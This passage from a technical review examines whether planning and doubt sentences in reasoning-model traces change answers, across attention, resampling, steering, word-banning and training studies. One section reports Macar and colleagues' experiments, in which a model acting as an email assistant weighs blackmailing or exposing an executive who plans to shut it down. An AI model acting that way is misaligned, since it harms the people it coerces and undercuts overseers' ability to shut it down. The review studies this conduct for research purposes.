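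A later revision includes an analysis with receiver heads. The team used correct traces from the 7-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, 50 on MATH problems and 50 on MMLU questions. In each trace, they labelled the ten sentences that received the most attention from 28 receiver heads. Active computation was the most common label on both sets of questions, which seems to contradict the finding by Bogdan's team that calculations receive little attention.

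The labelling makes this result hard to interpret. Hartman and colleagues labelled sentences by searching for keywords, such as "alternatively" for plans and "wait" for doubts, and counted any sentence without a keyword as active computation. A plan such as "Let me compute each term" could easily end up in that category.

Calculations are also common to begin with. If a trace of 144 sentences had the proportions that Bogdan's team reported, it would contain about 47 calculations and 22 plans. The top ten could then include more calculations than plans, such as four and three, but a smaller share of all calculations (9%) than of all plans (14%). The two studies may therefore be compatible.

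The labels had almost the same distribution on MATH and MMLU, with a correlation of 0.98. Hartman and colleagues take this as evidence that the mix of anchors does not depend on the dataset. But assigning every unmatched sentence to the same category would make any two datasets look more alike.

### AttriCoT

AttriCoT estimates the effect of one step on another without access to attention heads. Wei and colleagues divide a trace at blank lines, delete one step at a time and run the model over the remaining text. They record how the deletion changes the log probability of each later step, averaged over its tokens, and fit a linear model:

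log P(step t) ≈ γ_t + Σ β_{τ,t} · I(τ)

I(τ) is 1 if step τ is present and 0 if it is deleted. The sum covers all earlier steps and the parts of the prompt. When only one step is deleted at a time, β_{τ,t} is the amount by which the log probability of step t falls without step τ. The method needs about one pass through the model per step, whereas resampling needs a hundred full continuations per sentence.

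Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with an adapted version of attention suppression that deletes steps and measures KL divergence. For each step, they removed up to a fifth of the earlier text, starting with the parts each method ranked as most important, and measured how far the step's log probability fell. A larger fall means a better ranking. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, AttriCoT scored 4% to 19% higher on the five datasets. It also scored higher for the other three models, except that the adapted method was slightly ahead for Qwen3-8B on one set of logic puzzles. The test somewhat favours AttriCoT because it measures log probability, the quantity that AttriCoT estimates.

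Wei and colleagues leave the comparison of step types, such as plans, doubts and calculations, to future work. They measure influence by position and find it roughly constant through the middle of a trace. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, influence falls near the end on mathematics problems but rises there on the other datasets.

Someone could easily label the steps and rank the categories by their AttriCoT scores. But like attention suppression, this method would miss the effect a plan has through the calculations it leads to.

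## Inserting, suppressing and rewarding plans and doubt

Attention and resampling studies start from the sentences a model writes on its own. Researchers have also changed how much planning or doubt a model expresses to see whether its answers change. They have inserted sentences into reasoning traces, banned words such as "Wait", altered the model's internal activations and changed what training rewards.

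These experiments bear on two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a sentence was pivotal in its trace, and the second is that a model would answer better if it wrote more sentences of that kind. In Du and colleagues' geometry trace, the suspicion about point A was pivotal because there was an error there. Further suspicions were unnecessary, and one about a correct step could have led the model to replace it with a wrong one.

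Most of the experiments change doubt, not planning, probably because words like "Wait" are easy to find, add and remove.

### Handwritten doubts and the model's own

Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into traces in which a model, working as a company's email assistant, considers blackmailing or exposing an executive who plans to shut it down. The sentences expressed doubt, called for a pause, questioned the approach, or raised alternatives, consequences or ethical concerns, any of which might deter the model. The team mainly inserted them at the five positions in each trace with the highest counterfactual importance, but random positions gave similar results.

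They compared on-policy sentences, which the model itself writes at that point in the trace, with off-policy sentences, which were handwritten or taken from another model's trace or a different trace by the same model. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model write a batch of candidates for the next sentence and kept those whose embeddings matched the intended meaning. On-policy sentences changed how often the model chose blackmail or exposure much more than off-policy sentences did, which mostly had little or no effect. In some cases, the behaviour disappeared with on-policy sentences.

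Identical words in the same place have the same effect whether the model wrote them or a person typed them in. The advantage of the model's own sentences must therefore come from which sentences appear where. The model's own doubts tend to fit the text just before them. In one trace, the model speculates that someone else might have the executive's passcode, adds "However, that's speculative" and switches to writing to the board about strategic risks. In another, a person's inserted sentence, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", follows a plain fact from an email, which leaves little to be unsure about, and the model carries on as before. But even a doubt that fits may have no effect. In a different continuation from the same passcode passage and remark, the model moves on to the next email.

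The team also recorded how often an insertion changed the model's plan in the next few lines, and repeated this on MATH problems:

| Inserted sentence | Plan changed, blackmail | Plan changed, exposure | Plan changed, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 64.7% | 78.5% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 64.2% | 70.5% | 49.9% |
| From the same model, different trace | 62.0% | 77.8% | 48.6% |
| Resampled in place | 67.4% | 87.4% | 55.1% |

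In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones but had far less effect on the final decision. The model must often have returned to its original plan. Macar and colleagues observe that models ignore or quickly overwrite many off-policy edits. An immediate change of plan is therefore weak evidence that the sentence before it was pivotal.

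On MATH problems, handwritten sentences changed the plan more often than resampled ones, and 9.2% of them had no visible effect, compared with 32.3% of resampled sentences. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. However, resampled sentences had the larger average effect on a separate scale from 0 to 5, at 3.84 against 3.49. The scale can't be measuring the same thing as the labels, because if the 32.3% of resampled sentences labelled "no effect" had scored zero, the average could not have exceeded 3.4 even if all the others had scored 5. Neither measure shows whether the changes of plan led to better answers.

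### Doubt about wrong steps and correct ones

The simplest insertion is the word "Wait". In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues appended it to make a model keep reasoning, which improved results. The word contains no information about the problem, so it can help only if the model then finds something worth changing.

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested the effect of injecting doubt at a step known to be wrong or known to be correct. Four instruction-tuned models without reasoning training (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the 14.7B Phi-4) solved GSM8K and MATH problems in numbered steps. After each step, they gave separate percentages for their confidence in the step and their confidence that the solution was still on track. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first wrong step in each solution. On a benchmark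 with known errors, it found the exact step in 85 of 100 flawed solutions.

The models rarely detected their own errors. At the first wrong step, their average confidence that the solution was on track was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by ten points or more at fewer than 9% of Llama's errors and fewer than 2% of the other models' errors.

Theron cut the solutions just after the wrong step, set both percentages to a chosen value and sampled eight continuations. Comparing 10% with 95% isolates the effect of doubt, because both insertions have the same format. In another condition, Theron kept the model's own percentages and added "Wait, I think Step k contains an error", where k is the wrong step's number.

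| Model | Correct answers, own percentages | Correct answers, 95% | Correct answers, 10% | Correct answers, "Wait" sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% | 21.2% | 27.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 35.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6% | 4.7% | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| Phi-4 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 24.5% | 43.0% |

The difference between 10% and 95% is statistically significant for all four models (p ≤ 0.0022). This is direct evidence that a brief expression of doubt in the right place can change the answer. The effect size for Phi-4 is uncertain because it comes from only 25 wrong steps. The "Wait" sentence worked even better, but unlike an ordinary "Wait", it also identified the wrong step.

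Doubt about correct steps lowered accuracy. Theron cut correct solutions at similar points and again compared 10% with 95%. The share of continuations that ended correctly fell from 92.6% to 89.1% for Qwen, from 81.8% to 68.8% for Llama, from 69.7% to 62.1% for Mistral and from 93.8% to 75.7% for Phi-4.

Whether doubt helps overall depends on how often it falls on a wrong step. Let p be the share of doubts that do, g the gain from doubting a wrong step and l the loss from doubting a correct one. The average change in accuracy is:

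p · g − (1 − p) · l

This is positive only if p exceeds l / (g + l). For Llama, g is 10.2 percentage points and l is 13.0, so more than 56% of the doubts must fall on wrong steps. The threshold is about 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral. If a six-step solution has one wrong step and Llama doubts a step at random, the doubt falls on the wrong step one time in six, and the average loss is about 9 points. So a doubt can correct a particular solution even though more doubt would lower accuracy overall.

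Theron also told the models to re-examine earlier steps whenever the on-track percentage was below 50%. With a 10% tag at a wrong step, Llama backtracked in 92.3% of continuations but reached the correct answer in only 32.5%. With the same tag at a correct step, it backtracked in 91.7%. Llama was therefore responding to the tag, not to an error in the mathematics, and it usually failed to fix the error when there was one.

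### Banning hesitation words

If expressions of doubt are pivotal, preventing them should change answers. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, compiled a list of hesitation words from 32 runs of the reasoning model QwQ-32B. It includes "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "but", "maybe" and "check". While a model was writing, they lowered the scores of all tokens containing these words so far that it would almost never choose them. They ran three models trained with reinforcement learning, usually five times per benchmark:

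| Model | AMC 2023, normal → banned | AIME 2024, normal → banned | AIME 2025, normal → banned | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | 13–16% |

The AIME results show no clear change. Each competition has 30 problems, so five runs give 150 attempts, and a difference of two percentage points is only three attempts. The reasoning as a whole did affect accuracy. When the team instead used a prompt meant to make QwQ-32B skip its reasoning, its score on AIME 2024 fell from 73.3% to 46.7%.

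This is strong evidence that these models don't need all the hesitation they normally express, but weaker evidence against the claim that some doubts are pivotal, because the model can still express doubt without the banned words. In an AMC problem, Qwen3-32B still noticed and discarded a false root under the ban, then checked its answer in both original equations. Without the ban, it had derived essentially the same algebra five times. Bogdan and colleagues similarly found that when a model resampled an expression of doubt, it usually wrote another one. The ban also affects more than doubt, because the list includes common words such as "now", "other" and "any".

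The ban hurt the smaller, distilled Qwen3 models (4, 8 and 14 billion parameters) more. They lost about as much as Qwen3-32B on AMC 2023, but more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distillation, because a model that learned by copying traces may depend on their structure. But the distilled models are also smaller than Qwen3-32B, so size could be the cause. The cause matters because Bogdan's team found plans and doubts to be pivotal in distilled models.

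Other results suggest that distillation alone does not make a model depend on these words. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) describes a similar experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1. Penalizing "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and similar words shortened responses by about 1,000 tokens on average, with minimal loss of accuracy at five levels of difficulty. The problems may have been easier than AIME 2025, where the distilled Qwen3 models lost the most accuracy.

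The losses were also larger on some image tasks. Wang and colleagues tested Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a model that reasons about images, on the benchmark EMMA-mini. The ban shortened its traces by 60% and lowered its accuracy from 34.8% to 27.5%. On the other three image benchmarks, the model lost 1.8 to 2.5 points.

In the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* reports that inserting one "wait" made further ones about a hundred times more likely across 20 positions. An experiment that inserts one "wait" may therefore be measuring the effect of a long series of them, most of which are unrelated to any error.

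Methods that control when a model hesitates avoid some of the losses from a blanket ban. *Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes suppression depend on how certain the model is. It reports savings of 18.5% to 41.9% with accuracy preserved, including in distilled versions of R1. *CyclicReflex* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead varies the use of words such as "wait" and "but" in a repeating cycle. It reports that this improved performance in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and outperformed both *s1* and a method that penalises switching between lines of thought. The good results from both suppressing and scheduling hesitation are hard to explain if the total amount of doubt is what matters.

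### Changing activations instead of words

Researchers can also make a model more or less inclined to doubt without editing its text. They add a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the activations in one layer while the model writes. Venhoff and colleagues computed such vectors for backtracking and expressions of uncertainty in three distilled versions of R1:

u = (average activation where the behaviour occurs) − (average activation over all the data)

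The token just before each labelled passage was included to capture the point where the model switches to the behaviour. On 50 new tasks, adding the vector for backtracking or uncertainty increased the share of text showing that behaviour, and subtracting it reduced the share, which shows that the activations help produce the behaviour. The evaluation did not test whether a model that backtracks more also answers better.

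The vectors need not work by making the word "Wait" more likely. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a vector, computed from a base model's activations, that made the corresponding reasoning model backtrack without directly raising the scores of backtracking words. Vectors from later layers did raise those scores but were less effective at producing backtracking. Adding "Wait" to a trace also does not add one well-defined kind of reasoning, because the word can introduce several kinds of behaviour. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025), internal features that made the word more or less likely led variously to restarting the problem, recalling knowledge, expressing uncertainty and double-checking.

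Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, did measure accuracy. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into separate features, on the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model. They looked for features that were active around words such as "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively", then inspected examples and chose 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

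Amplifying these features did not generally help. On MATH-500, 9 of the 46 raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 made little difference or lowered it by up to 2 points, and 8 lowered it by up to 4 points. The team then tested a selection more fully, taking the majority answer from four attempts. Four of the results were:

| Amplified feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | Average tokens on AIME 2024 |
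|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12,400 |
| Uncertainty (61104) | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12,000 |
| Exploration (25953) | 60.0% | 94.2% | 53.0% | 12,800 |
| Reflection (4395) | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 14,700 |
| Reflection (46691) | 56.7% | 94.2% | 54.0% | 14,000 |

Amplifying the uncertainty feature gave the largest gain on AIME, from 16 correct answers out of 30 to 20. This is the best result from several features, so part of it may be luck. The MATH-500 gains are probably somewhat inflated too, because the team used that benchmark to select the features. If the gains are real, they do not come simply from longer traces, because amplifying the uncertainty feature slightly shortened the traces, while amplifying the two reflection features lengthened them and helped less on AIME.

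### Steering at the right moment

A later study separates the ability to reason in a certain way from knowing when to do it. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to make base models perform like the reasoning models built from them. They used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, without deciding on the categories in advance, and trained a steering vector for each one in the base model. The two models then worked together:

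1. At each token, the team compared the next tokens that the base model and the reasoning model predicted.
2. If the predictions agreed, the combined system wrote that token.
3. If they disagreed, the reasoning model's activations determined the category, and the system applied that category's vector to the base model.
4. The base model, with the vector applied, produced the next token.

The team measured how much of the gap in accuracy this closed:

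recovery = (combined accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning accuracy − base accuracy)

On GSM8K, for example, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5%, the combined system 95.5%, and a reasoning model trained from the base model by reinforcement learning 97.2%. The combined system thus recovered about 94% of the gap between the two models. Across four such pairs of models and three mathematics benchmarks, it recovered about 76% of the gap on average, even though it steered only 5% to 12% of tokens.

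The method worked much less well with distilled models. The paper gives an average recovery of 11%, but the four distilled pairs in its results average about 8%. Including QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, brings the average to 11%. Venhoff's team concludes that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation teaches new ones. They acknowledge that the low recovery could instead mean their vectors failed to capture what the distilled models do.

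Their control experiments show that the gain from steering depends on which category is applied and where. They tested two model pairs trained by reinforcement learning, with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, for which the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500. Applying randomly chosen categories recovered only 20% to 28%. Steering at random positions recovered 28% for the larger pair and −8% for the smaller one, meaning the smaller base model did worse than it did without steering.

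This fits the claim that a few points in a trace have a large influence, but it is not specific to plans and doubts. The categories cover reasoning in general, including numerical work, and the main results do not show how much each category contributes. The reasoning model also supplies information at every token, so the base model is not finding the important points on its own.

### Rewarding or penalising doubt during training

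Training can change how often a model plans and expresses doubt, without any intervention during generation. Gandhi and colleagues (2025) identified four behaviours that expert humans and strong language models share: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. They argue that these habits enable a model to improve through further training. Setting subgoals and working backwards are forms of planning, and backtracking is a form of uncertainty management, so on their account both categories play a role in learning as well as in a single reasoning trace.

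Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, trained models to doubt less in the later parts of long solutions. They identified likely points of hesitation by entropy, which measures how undecided the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p(v) · ln p(v)

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero if the model assigns all the probability to one token and about 0.69 if it splits the probability equally between two. In MATH-500 traces from the 7-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, the highest-entropy passages often contained words such as "maybe", "perhaps", "wait" and "check".

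The team first cut finished traces at these points and had the model answer from what was left. Removing the last segment saved 26.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.6%. Removing the last four saved 67.4% and lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. Late hesitation and the text after it therefore often added little to accuracy, but some of the earlier text mattered.

In training, the model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the shortest correct one set a reference length. Solutions normally receive credit according to whether they are correct. For a correct solution longer than the reference, Jiang and colleagues reduced the credit of certain tokens:

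credit of token t = A − β · η · λ(t)

A is the solution's ordinary credit, β sets the strength of the penalty, η rises with the solution's excess length and λ(t) depends on the token's position. The penalty applies only to tokens that are among the solution's 10% highest in entropy and come after the reference length. All other tokens keep the credit A, including early hesitations and all tokens in incorrect solutions.

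| Model and benchmarks | Accuracy before → after | Average tokens before → after |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, four mathematics benchmarks | 64.9% → 68.7% | 6,467 → 3,048 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, four mathematics benchmarks | 74.1% → 75.2% | 4,712 → 2,510 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, AIME, law and science | 27.0% → 29.9% | 14,477 → 6,894 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME, law and science | 45.1% → 47.1% | 11,631 → 5,940 |

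So both models improved on average while writing about half as much. Not all of the improvement comes from penalising hesitation, since the baseline models had no further training. Laser, a method that adjusts rewards by length without singling out high-entropy tokens, raised the smaller model to 68.2% on the same four mathematics benchmarks, most of the way to the 68.7% reached with Jiang's method. The choice of tokens did matter within Jiang's method, however. Penalising the same number of random tokens gave the 7-billion-parameter model 88.5% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 91.7% for the full method and 92.7% before training.

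The penalty can also fall on a pivotal expression of doubt. Suppose the shortest correct solution has 800 tokens, and another solution follows a wrong approach until "Wait" at token 900 makes the model start again and succeed. That "Wait" comes after the reference length, so it would lose credit if its entropy was high. Penalising it could still make sense, because training might lead the model to avoid the wrong approach from the start. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that further reasoning can be useful exploration or redundant checking, and that the shortest correct solution isn't always the right reference, especially for problems the model can barely solve.

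*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) argues that a minority of high-entropy tokens drives effective reinforcement learning for reasoning. This is compatible with Jiang's results, because their method penalises only the high-entropy tokens that come after a shorter solution would have ended.

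## How often doubt and reflection change the answer

Several teams have studied doubt without intervening, by counting how often a model questions or revises its work in finished traces and checking what happens to the answer. Counting takes much less compute than resampling, so these studies can cover many more traces, in one case over a million. The teams found that reflection seldom changes an answer and that traces with more doubt are often less likely to be correct. Both findings seem to conflict with the claim that doubt is pivotal.

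### Answers before and after reflection

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what models write after reaching an answer but before they stop reasoning. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of competition mathematics problems. They used another model, gpt-oss-120b, to find every line in each trace that answered the problem or was one trivial step from an answer. Human annotators checked 426 of these candidate answers and accepted 94%.

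Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. The answer stayed the same in over 90% of reflections, and for most models it changed from wrong to right in fewer than 2%.

These percentages can understate how much reflection matters to a trace. Suppose a model reaches a wrong answer, corrects it and then confirms the correct answer five times. Only one of the six reflections is corrective, but without it the final answer would have been wrong. Such repetition is common, especially on easier problems. Qwen3-8B gave about seven candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 and about four on AIME 2024.

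Comparing the first candidate answer with the final one avoids this problem. Averaged over the five sets, the final answer was more accurate by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the model, although 17% to 48% of the tokens came after the first candidate. Qwen3-8B gained the most:

| Problems | First candidate correct | Final answer correct | Gain | Loss when stopped at first candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
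| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Average | 81.2% | 84.7% | 3.5 | 3.8 |

The gains look small partly because most first answers are already right. On MATH-500, the share of wrong answers fell by two thirds, from 7.8% to 2.6%, but on AIME 2024 it barely fell.

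The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which a small detector model stopped the reasoning as soon as it found a candidate answer. On average, stopping early lowered accuracy by about as much as accuracy rose between the first and final answers, but the two figures differ in individual rows. On Olympiad Bench and MATH-500, the loss was smaller than the gain. Answers to these problems are often expressions instead of whole numbers, so the scoring program may have rejected some first candidates that were right but badly written. On the AIME problems, the loss was larger, perhaps because the detector sometimes stopped the model too early.

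The count also leaves out any doubt expressed before the first candidate answer. For example, if a model abandons a bad method before reaching an answer, that doesn't count as reflection. Qwen3-8B wrote about 74% of its tokens before its first candidate answer on AIME 2024, compared with 52% on MATH-500.

Reflections may be more useful as training material than in the trace where they occur. Kang and colleagues trained two models on traces cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The models trained on traces with six candidates scored about 4 points higher than those trained on traces with one, and nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. Raising the share of training traces with a corrective reflection from 0% to 100% did not make the models better at correcting themselves.

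Mathematics problems have one correct answer, so corrections are easy to recognise. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) gave eight models a more open task, writing new trick questions for a psychological test. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single correct one, and could not copy a known question. After seeing their failures, the models wrote an explanation or advice and tried again. Because these second attempts were prompted, the study does not test doubt within a reasoning trace.

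The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44% after reflection and a second attempt. A second attempt with the same 23% chance of success would have raised the share to about 41% without reflection, so the reflection may have added little. When a second attempt failed, it had the same type of fault as the first in 85% of cases, compared with about 75% expected from how common each fault was. Other language models did the grading and agreed only moderately with human graders.

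### Doubt and wrong answers

A second kind of study compares traces that contain a behaviour with traces that don't. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for "aha" moments, in which a model switches approach partway through a trace. Such a shift usually combines a sentence expressing doubt with one stating a new plan. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models by reinforcement learning on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-vehicle puzzle. GPT-4o labelled over a million traces, counting a shift only if the text contained a cue such as "wait" and the approach changed.

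About 6% of traces contained a shift. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, only 2.6% of traces with a shift ended correctly, compared with 16.4% of the others. But about 83% of its shifts came from Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift, so most of the traces with shifts would almost certainly have failed anyway. On mathematics alone, 14.4% of traces with a shift ended correctly, compared with 32.7% of those without.

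Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, made the same kind of comparison for nine behaviours. GPT-4o labelled 15,282 traces from 15 models on six benchmarks, marking each behaviour as present or absent in the whole trace. The team then calculated what they call behavioural lift:

lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

Lift is the accuracy of traces that contain a behavior minus the accuracy of traces that don't, so it can't be compared directly with the importance of a sentence. For models that reason about images, the lift was +0.066 for planning (56.0% of traces with it were correct, versus 49.4% without) and −0.161 for acknowledging uncertainty (44.7% versus 60.7%). For text-only models, the lift was +0.263 for planning and −0.139 for acknowledging uncertainty.

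Planning also means something different here. The label applies to any trace that breaks the problem into explicit steps, which 80% of the text-only traces did, and doesn't single out the sentences that choose a new method.

Behaviours such as confidence that matches the strength of the reasoning had the highest lifts. Text-only traces with that label were correct 99.6% of the time, compared with 20.0% for those without it. GPT-4o had access to the correct answer when it assigned the labels, which could easily influence its judgement of whether confidence was justified. The label for uncertainty should be less affected, because phrases like "I'm not sure" are visible in the text.

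### Confounding by difficulty

Hard problems produce more doubt and more wrong answers, so the two will go together even if doubt has no effect at all. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones, whether or not it expresses doubt. It expresses doubt in 20% of its traces on easy problems and 80% of those on hard ones. With 100 traces of each kind, the results are:

| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Total correct |
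|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with doubt | 18 of 20 correct | 24 of 80 correct | 42% |
| Traces without doubt | 72 of 80 correct | 6 of 20 correct | 78% |

Traces with doubt are 36 points less accurate, although doubt made no difference to any of them. In real traces, behaviour also varies with difficulty. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that models generate more hypotheses as problems in the MATH dataset get harder and traces get longer.

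Comparing several traces for the same problem removes this source of error. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did so with a regression that allowed for each problem's difficulty, and Nyandwi and colleagues by sampling eight traces for each of 250 MATH-500 problems from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between traces with and without each behaviour:

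| Behaviour | Across all problems | Within the same problem |
|---|---|---|
| Change of approach, mathematics | −18.4 | −8.3 |
| Change of approach, crosswords | +10.5 | +3.3 (not significant) |
| Acknowledging uncertainty | −14.5 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Planning | +30.5 | +12.0 |
| Self-correction | +16.5 | +26.7 |
| Testing hypotheses | +0.6 | +4.8 |

For the last four rows, the first column covers four text-only reasoning models on three benchmarks, so the columns differ in more than difficulty. Even so, the negative association for uncertainty disappears within the same problem, which makes the original −0.161 and −0.139 poor evidence that doubt harms reasoning.

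The two studies seem to disagree about revision. In one, changing approach is associated with lower accuracy, while in the other, self-correction is associated with higher accuracy. The studies used different models and different labels, and fixing a slip counts as self-correction but not as a change of approach. GPT-4o may also have been more likely to identify a correction when the correction led to the answer GPT-4o had been given.

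Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, studied a broader category called review, which covers checking, restating and going back. They sampled 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models on mathematics and science questions, and had another model label each passage as progress or review. For most models, traces with a larger share of review were less often correct than other traces for the same question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception on mathematics, where traces with more review were more often correct.

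### Traces that have already gone wrong

Comparing traces for the same problem still doesn't isolate the effect of doubt. A trace with a mistake is more likely to contain doubt because there is something to fix, and it may also be more likely to fail, even if the doubt helped. In Theron's experiment, pointing out a wrong step nearly tripled Llama-3.1-8B's success rate, but the model still succeeded far less often than it did from correct steps. A count of those traces would link doubt to failure despite this benefit.

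Evidence from Feng and colleagues fits this explanation. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a diagram of its steps and mark the abandoned branches. For all ten models, including Claude, the share of steps in abandoned branches predicted wrong answers, and it did so more consistently than the share of review. When they removed the abandoned branches from incorrect traces and let the model continue, accuracy improved substantially. The false starts therefore caused some of the errors, and much of the review may have been a response to them.

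D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that prompting the 1.5-billion-parameter model to reconsider raised its accuracy on mathematics problems, although the model's own changes of approach were associated with lower accuracy on the same problems. They ran the model a second time on each problem, with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with about 50,600 wrong answers becoming right and 23,500 right answers becoming wrong. The cue also told the model to think step by step, which may have helped even without the prompt to reconsider.

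### Doubt set off by a first guess

Doubt can also appear when nothing has gone wrong. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model forms a rough guess as soon as it reads a question, and that it keeps re-examining its work if the result differs from the guess. In one example, R1 would have answered without reasoning that "strawberry" has two r's, and it keeps checking long after it has correctly counted three.

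To estimate the guess, the team made each model answer every question 64 times without reasoning. They then split the questions into a close half and a distant half, based on how far these answers were from the one the model gave after reasoning. Traces in the distant half were 21% to 43% longer on letter counting, logic puzzles and AIME 2024, across R1, QwQ-32B and the 14-billion-parameter distilled model that Bogdan and colleagues used. They also tended to contain more words such as "wait".

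Harder questions could again explain this, since a model's guesses are probably worse on them. Dang and colleagues point out that the model took about equally long to reach its first answer whether the guess was close or distant, so most of the extra length came afterwards. They also tested the explanation with two interventions on the distilled model:

- They deleted the question from the prompt once the model had reached its first answer. The text after that point became 31% to 53% shorter. Accuracy fell by less than one point on letter counting and rose on the harder tasks, although on AIME 2024 the rise was a single problem out of 30.
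- They trained the model on statements that gave a wrong count for a particular word. Its traces for that word averaged 455 tokens, compared with 356 after training on wrong statements about other words. Training on correct statements shortened traces from 601 tokens to 412.

The second result is good evidence that a wrong guess can cause extra reflection, at least in letter counting. If the reasoning is already correct, there is no error to fix, which may help explain why so many reflections just confirm the earlier answer. A wrong guess could still be useful if it happened to make the model recheck a wrong step.

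### Rare doubts with large effects

Expressions of doubt can have a larger average effect than calculations even if most of the doubts change nothing. Suppose 92 of 100 expressions of doubt leave the probability of an answer unchanged and the other eight change it by 0.4, while 100 calculations each change it by 0.01. The mean effect is 0.032 for doubt (8 × 0.4 / 100) and 0.01 for calculation.

Bogdan and colleagues used KL divergence, which widens the gap. Suppose there are two possible answers, each with a probability of 0.5 before a given sentence. A sentence that moves one answer's probability to 0.9 gives a divergence of about 0.51 nats, and one that moves it to 0.51 gives about 0.0002. The mean divergence is then about 0.041 for the doubts and 0.0002 for the calculations, a ratio of roughly 200 instead of 3. A few very influential doubts could therefore put the whole category near the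 top of the resampling ranking.

Some published figures support this reading. Du and colleagues found that consequential steps were rare but large, with a median jump of about 0.31. In their geometry trace, one suspicion had no effect while a similar one had a large effect. Nyandwi and colleagues found that accuracy was 12 points higher with self-correction across all text-only traces, but 39 points higher among traces, with or without images, in which GPT-4o had found a failure. The larger gap is what one would expect if corrections matter mainly when there is something to correct, though both figures are only correlations.

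Other figures suggest a smaller average effect than in the example. Even if 2.5% of doubts were consequential, five times the average rate in Du's long traces, and each caused a jump of 0.31, the mean would be only about 0.008, slightly below the figure for calculations in the example. Qwen3-8B made about 4.4 reflections per trace, which together added 3.5 points of accuracy, also about 0.008 each. That figure subtracts harmful changes from helpful ones and leaves out moves between wrong answers, but both kinds of change would raise a KL divergence.

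The contrast with calculation has less support. Calculations ranked alongside doubt in the correct long traces that Du and colleagues studied, so they may also have a few large effects and many negligible ones, unlike the uniform 0.01 in the example. We can't tell from the averages that Bogdan and colleagues plotted, because a few large effects and many moderate ones can give the same mean. Comparing the median and the largest effects for each kind of sentence would show which pattern produced the ranking.

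## Tasks other than mathematics

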